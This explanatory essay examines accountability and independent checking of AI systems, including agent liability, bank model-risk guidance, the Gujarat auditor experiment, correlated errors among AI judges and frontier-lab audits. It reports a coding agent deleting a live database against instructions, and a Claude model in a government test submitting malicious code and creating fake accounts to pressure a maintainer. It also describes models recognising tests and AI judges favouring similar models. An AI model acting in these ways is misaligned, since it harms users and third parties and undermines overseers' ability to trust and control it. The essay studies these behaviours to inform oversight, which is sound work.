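Users of an agent can complain to the company that sold it, and even if another company developed the model, the seller can often fix the fault by limiting what the agent has permission to touch. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which makes coding tools using other companies' models. He told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive apologized publicly and had the company fix the fault, without changing the model, by separating test databases from live ones so that an agent working on one couldn't damage the other.

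Compensation is harder to get. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, generally limit its liability to the larger of $100 and what the user paid in the previous year. A programmer on a $20 monthly plan whose agent destroys a month of work could claim at most $240 under that limit.

Someone who never used the agent has no contract. If Lemkin's database had been lost for good, an executive listed in it might never have known that an agent was involved. It is usually most practical to complain to the business that used the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after traveling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

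The harmed person can also complain to a data protection authority in the EU if the agent mishandled personal data, or sue the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes suing easier by treating software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant can seek compensation from the maker for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone if an agent wrongly refused them a loan or a refund.

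If one firm owns the model, the product and the logs, claimants know whom to blame, but that firm holds the evidence. A hospital suing an integrated supplier is in the same position.

### Are these markets open or closing?

Cursor, a startup founded in 2022, became a major seller of AI coding tools without a frontier model of its own. It built Composer from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When one supplier threatened to leave, another offered more capacity the same day, and the first supplier stayed. SpaceX told Reuters that it is "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models."

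The startup is no longer independent. Its suppliers had built competing products, and it sold itself to SpaceX, which had enough computing to reduce its dependence on them. IDC expects coding tools and models to become more tightly integrated. Semafor points out that when a customer chooses Grok, SpaceX can now collect both the subscription and the payment for the model, and that it can offer Grok as a cheaper option. The lower price comes from removing a markup, and customers may well benefit. Collecting both payments also gives SpaceX a reason to favor Grok over the other models it offers, whatever it says about them.

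In the December analysis *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues that the outcome isn't settled. He builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models will become and how much capital a competitive one will require.

| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI: models are cheap, and value moves to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, but only a few very large companies can produce them |
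| Models that differ | Specialized Frontiers: general models are alike, but firms with special data lead in particular fields | Big AI: each generation needs more computing, data and money, so the largest companies dominate |

Gahntz finds a risk of concentration in all four scenarios, though in different places. Suppliers of chips and computing gain in every scenario. Application developers do well when models are cheap and interchangeable; otherwise, large integrated companies may squeeze them. Only the Big AI scenario would justify the very high valuations of the frontier developers. He recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, including requirements that systems work together, lower costs for switching cloud providers and public purchasing that supports alternatives.

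The Cursor case doesn't fit neatly into any one of these. Composer's origin in a free model suggests that models are becoming interchangeable, but the three months of negotiation over Astra suggest that the best ones aren't yet. SpaceX's reason for buying Cursor, to combine a large coding business with a large supply of computing power, fits Big AI best.

For people affected by AI decisions, Specialized Frontiers may matter most. If special data produce the best models in each field, then the insurers that already hold the claims could have the best models for medical coverage. They would also make the coverage decisions, and a separate developer would struggle to build a rival model that could reveal their mistakes. Xu and colleagues' model is consistent with this, because integration becomes more profitable as learning from use gets stronger.

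An open market might also become concentrated suddenly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railroads and warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A failing startup's customers would probably welcome a buyer, and a regulator would find it hard to block the sale if the startup would otherwise close. The buyer would also get the startup's usage data.

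### An exemption for slowing down together

In October 2026 a dispute broke out over whether the leading AI developers should be exempt from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown in development. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

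The companies need an antitrust exemption because US law treats an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce much like an agreement to fix prices. The case for granting the exemption is that no developer wants to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each believe that slowing down would make their models safer, but that they would lose a tenth of their customers if the other carried on. Both carry on, even if each would prefer that they both slowed down. A binding agreement would solve this, but a private promise wouldn't, because either developer could abandon it.

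The administration's objection is also sound, because the same agreement could protect the leading developers from competition. A limit on only the largest training runs would let smaller developers catch up, but a limit that applied to every developer, or one that let the current leaders decide who could train a large model, would preserve their lead.

Owning products complicates even a limit on the size of training runs. If the leading developers stopped training larger models for a year, they would still collect data from their chatbots and coding tools. A developer without a popular product would end the year with a model of similar size but a year's less usage data to improve it. An exemption could address this by covering the use of customers' data as well as the size of training runs, but someone outside the companies would then have to check both.

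## Independent checks: validators, auditors and other models

A checker would have to be independent of the organization it checks, whether it is checking AI developers' compliance with a slowdown agreement, an insurer's denials or a bank's credit scores. To judge a checker's independence, it helps to ask who pays it, who gives it data, and whether it would make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

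The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were largely independent of Epic. They worked for a customer of Epic's, took their data from their own hospital's records, and used a different definition of sepsis. The definition mattered as much as who paid them. If they had identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic did, they might well have confirmed Epic's figures.

A checker can also pass two of the questions and fail the third. An auditor paid by the government will learn little if the company chooses which files to hand over. UnitedHealth's review of its own medical policies left out how staff apply them.

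### Checkers inside a bank

A firm can make some of its own staff fairly independent of the rest. The best-known attempt to describe how is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered models that banks build and models they buy, including those that decide who gets a loan.

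The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance on model risk management was "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to fix them. The regulators thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators generally shouldn't be the model's developers or users, or have a stake in whether it passes, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business, and they need the authority to take their findings to someone senior enough to act.

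The regulators suggested that a record of the bank changing models because of validators' findings is a practical sign of the validators' influence. An examiner can look for this without understanding the models. If validators have reviewed 200 models and never forced a change, either the models are remarkably good or the validators are weak.

The regulators also warned that the people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They may believe a model is safe because its decisions look profitable. An insurer's managers would have the same problem with a model that predicts short nursing home stays, since its errors help their budgets.

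Banks were also supposed to track overrides, the cases where staff set aside a model's output, and to study how they turned out. Overrides can reveal some of the false denials that don't normally show up in a lender's records. Suppose a model rejects 300 applicants, loan officers approve 50 of them anyway, and 45 of those repay, a rate of 90%. The officers presumably picked the most promising applicants, so the other 250 would probably do worse, but the bank now has a reason to test a random sample of them.

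Good judgment inside a firm doesn't always prevail. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, whose experiment on auditors is described below, cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency that rated bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

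Regulators wrote the 2011 guidance to protect the bank, and they described the harm from a bad model as financial loss, poor business decisions or damage to the bank's reputation. Wrongly refusing a borrower therefore matters under the guidance only if it harms the bank. A validator could be completely independent of the modeling team and still have no reason to look for wrongly refused borrowers.

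### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge by experts with enough independence and standing to bring about changes, but it is shorter and looser. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the other documents the agency withdrew that day, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

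| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators' incentives | Separation from developers, and pay tied to the quality of reviews | "Sufficient independence"; nothing on pay |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Users who benefit from a model's errors | A warning that they seldom object | No warning |
| Overrides | Track and analyze them | Nothing |
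| Harm that counts | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Models covered | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, excluding generative AI and AI agents |
| Banks that don't follow it | Should bring their policies into line | Face no criticism from supervisors for that alone |

The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or run unsafe risks. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

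The change is defensible, because a bank can meet a long list of procedures without anyone seriously questioning a model. The agencies now state that the quality of validation depends more on its rigor than on how the bank is organized, and the 2011 guidance also said that independence isn't an end in itself. But rigor is hard to see from outside, while an examiner can easily check whether validators report to the people whose models they review.

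The exclusion of generative AI leaves a gap. The agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of it, and in November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework ranks uses by their possible consequences, so a simple program that can move money may count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more independent validation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank that lets an AI agent handle loan applications must still obey lending law, but neither document requires it to have the agent tested independently.

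### Who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports too many problems. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can't do this.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. On paper, auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their license for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

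The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
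- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates (soot and dust) just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
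| Repeat readings of particulates in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than the repeat readings did, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the repeat readings showed that only 41% did. Many auditors seem to have invented passing numbers that would not attract attention. The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance.

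Some audit firms worked in both groups during the same year and reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

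### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers can't answer this from the experiment, because the plants received the reform as a package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The researchers have weaker evidence on some parts.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the new pay began. Nobody randomized the timing, so another change that January could explain the jump. Repeat visits probably helped as well. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected repeat visit at a plant under the old system seem to have reported more accurately afterward. The higher fee can't have worked simply by giving auditors more money for measurements, because firms that worked in both groups had that money in both.

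Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, adequate fees and repeat visits depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random for a low fee still can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee is high but there are no repeat visits, an auditor can collect it and also accept a payment from the plant. Repeat visits do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency then wins auditors business.

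If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being repeated by a college, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### From pollution to AI

The problem of client-paid auditors also arises outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

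The remedy may be harder to apply to AI audits. A smokestack has a true level of pollution that a second team can measure ten days later. Some AI audits are similar. Two teams can calculate a credit model's error rate from the same loans, or review the same random sample of an insurer's denials, and a large disagreement would mean that one of them had made a mistake. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Paying auditors for agreement would then reward them for guessing the other team's conclusion.

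Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Probably far fewer organizations can test a frontier model, so a company might get the same two or three repeatedly. An auditor who hoped to sell the company other services would still have a reason to be lenient, whoever paid for the audit.

Gujarat's regulator also had the power to punish polluters. About one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Accurate reports led plants to reduce pollution because a bad report could lead to costly penalties. Accurate audits wouldn't have the same effect if nobody acted on them.

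### When the checker makes the same mistakes

People can't read every decision an AI system makes, so firms increasingly use a second model to check the first. The second model won't catch the first one's errors if it is wrong about the same cases, even if an independent party pays for the check and the data are good.

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 false claims, and each wrongly accepts 100 of them. If their errors are independent, both models accept about 10 of the same claims (1%). They disagree about the other 90 or so that the first model accepted, so a person knows to review those. If the models make exactly the same errors, both accept the same 100 claims (10%), and the second model exposes none of the first model's errors. Each model's error rate is 10% in both cases, so the firm can't tell from those rates alone how much the errors overlap.

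Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. The share of false claims that both models accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. The table applies it to a first model with a 10% error rate. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using one of their methods.

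| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% | 49% |
| Identical errors | 10% | 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

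A more accurate checker from the same family does better here than an equally accurate one from another family. Choosing a weaker model for variety makes things worse.

Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models from five families and had them judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. Pairs from different families shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, only slightly below the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same one. Shared error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would learn more by testing its own pair of models than by checking who made them.

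The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is true. Probes lowered shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers.

Two models' errors may overlap more when one grades the other's work than when both judge fixed claims, and the grader may also be biased. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as judges prefer their own writing. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models become more capable. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*,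 measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or a basic design.

Adding more judges may not solve this, because their judgments can be correlated. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judges. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

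### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert. The firm gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the firm knows this without doing the arithmetic.

An insurer could check two models for contradictions by asking them whether a patient still needs nursing care and, separately, whether she no longer needs it. This is useful because insurers often don't know what happened to the patient afterward, and the check doesn't require that information. An outside auditor with access to the models could run it too.

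The check misses any consistent error. In the researchers' example, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, because rejecting the true claim makes the error look like a correct answer. If a developer trains a model to be consistent, most of its errors will be of this kind, so a clean result would be least informative for the most consistent models.

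The researchers also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar kinds (guessing would score 0.5). A firm could use the detector to decide which cases a person should read first, but would need to train it on some of the firm's own cases with known correct answers.

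Models can also share mistakes because they learned from the same kind of data. Predicting patients' costs was standard in the industry that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, so a hospital that compared two vendors' models would probably have found that they agreed about which patients to help, and might have been reassured. The researchers could see the bias against Black patients because they also had blood tests and diagnoses. A checker may therefore gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another vendor's model.

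### Checks on frontier developers

Some of the most important figures about frontier AI come from the developers' own models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, but the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic therefore paid for the check, provided the records and used raters closely related to the model being rated. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such raters could rate Claude too highly.

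The February figure limits how much a constant bias could matter. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, they would have reported about 10% in February, but they reported under 1%. A bias that grows with Claude's involvement is harder to rule out. When a model does much of a project without directing it, a rater has to decide who led, and Anthropic presumably had more projects like that in August. Anthropic could test for this bias by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the August work without seeing the models' ratings.

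The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, doesn't depend on developers for its funding. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Both organizations published accounts of the incident in October, the institute in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

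The institute and Anthropic had different evidence. The institute had run the test, so it had the record of what happened and could replay the scenario with changes. It found, for instance, that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make an attack less likely. Anthropic had trained the model, so it was better placed to find out why the model behaved this way, and the institute would have needed its cooperation to investigate the training. If Anthropic had run the test alone, the public would have had only the company's word for what the model did.

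The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Gujarat's plants had a similar advantage because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how a model normally behaves if the model recognizes the test.

### The auditors due by December 31

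On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the Trump administration to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement adds deadlines to a September accord, which the vice president had presented as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

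The companies will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and will presumably pay them too. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding. An auditor's access to models, test results and internal messages will therefore depend mainly on its contract with the company. The schedule also puts the hiring before the control standards, so an auditor could start work before knowing what to audit against.

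Auditors will probably need AI to review a developer's code and records. An auditor that uses the developer's own model risks missing the same problems the model misses. A rival developer's model would still miss some of those problems, and using it could expose the developer's confidential records to a competitor. An unrelated but weaker model might miss more than either.

The companies could adopt much of the Gujarat reform without a new law. They could pay auditors through a common fund, let an outside body assign them, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. Auditors would then have more reason to report what they find. But the companies would not face the penalties that made Gujarat's dirtiest plants clean up, because a nonbinding accord doesn't force them to act on a bad report.
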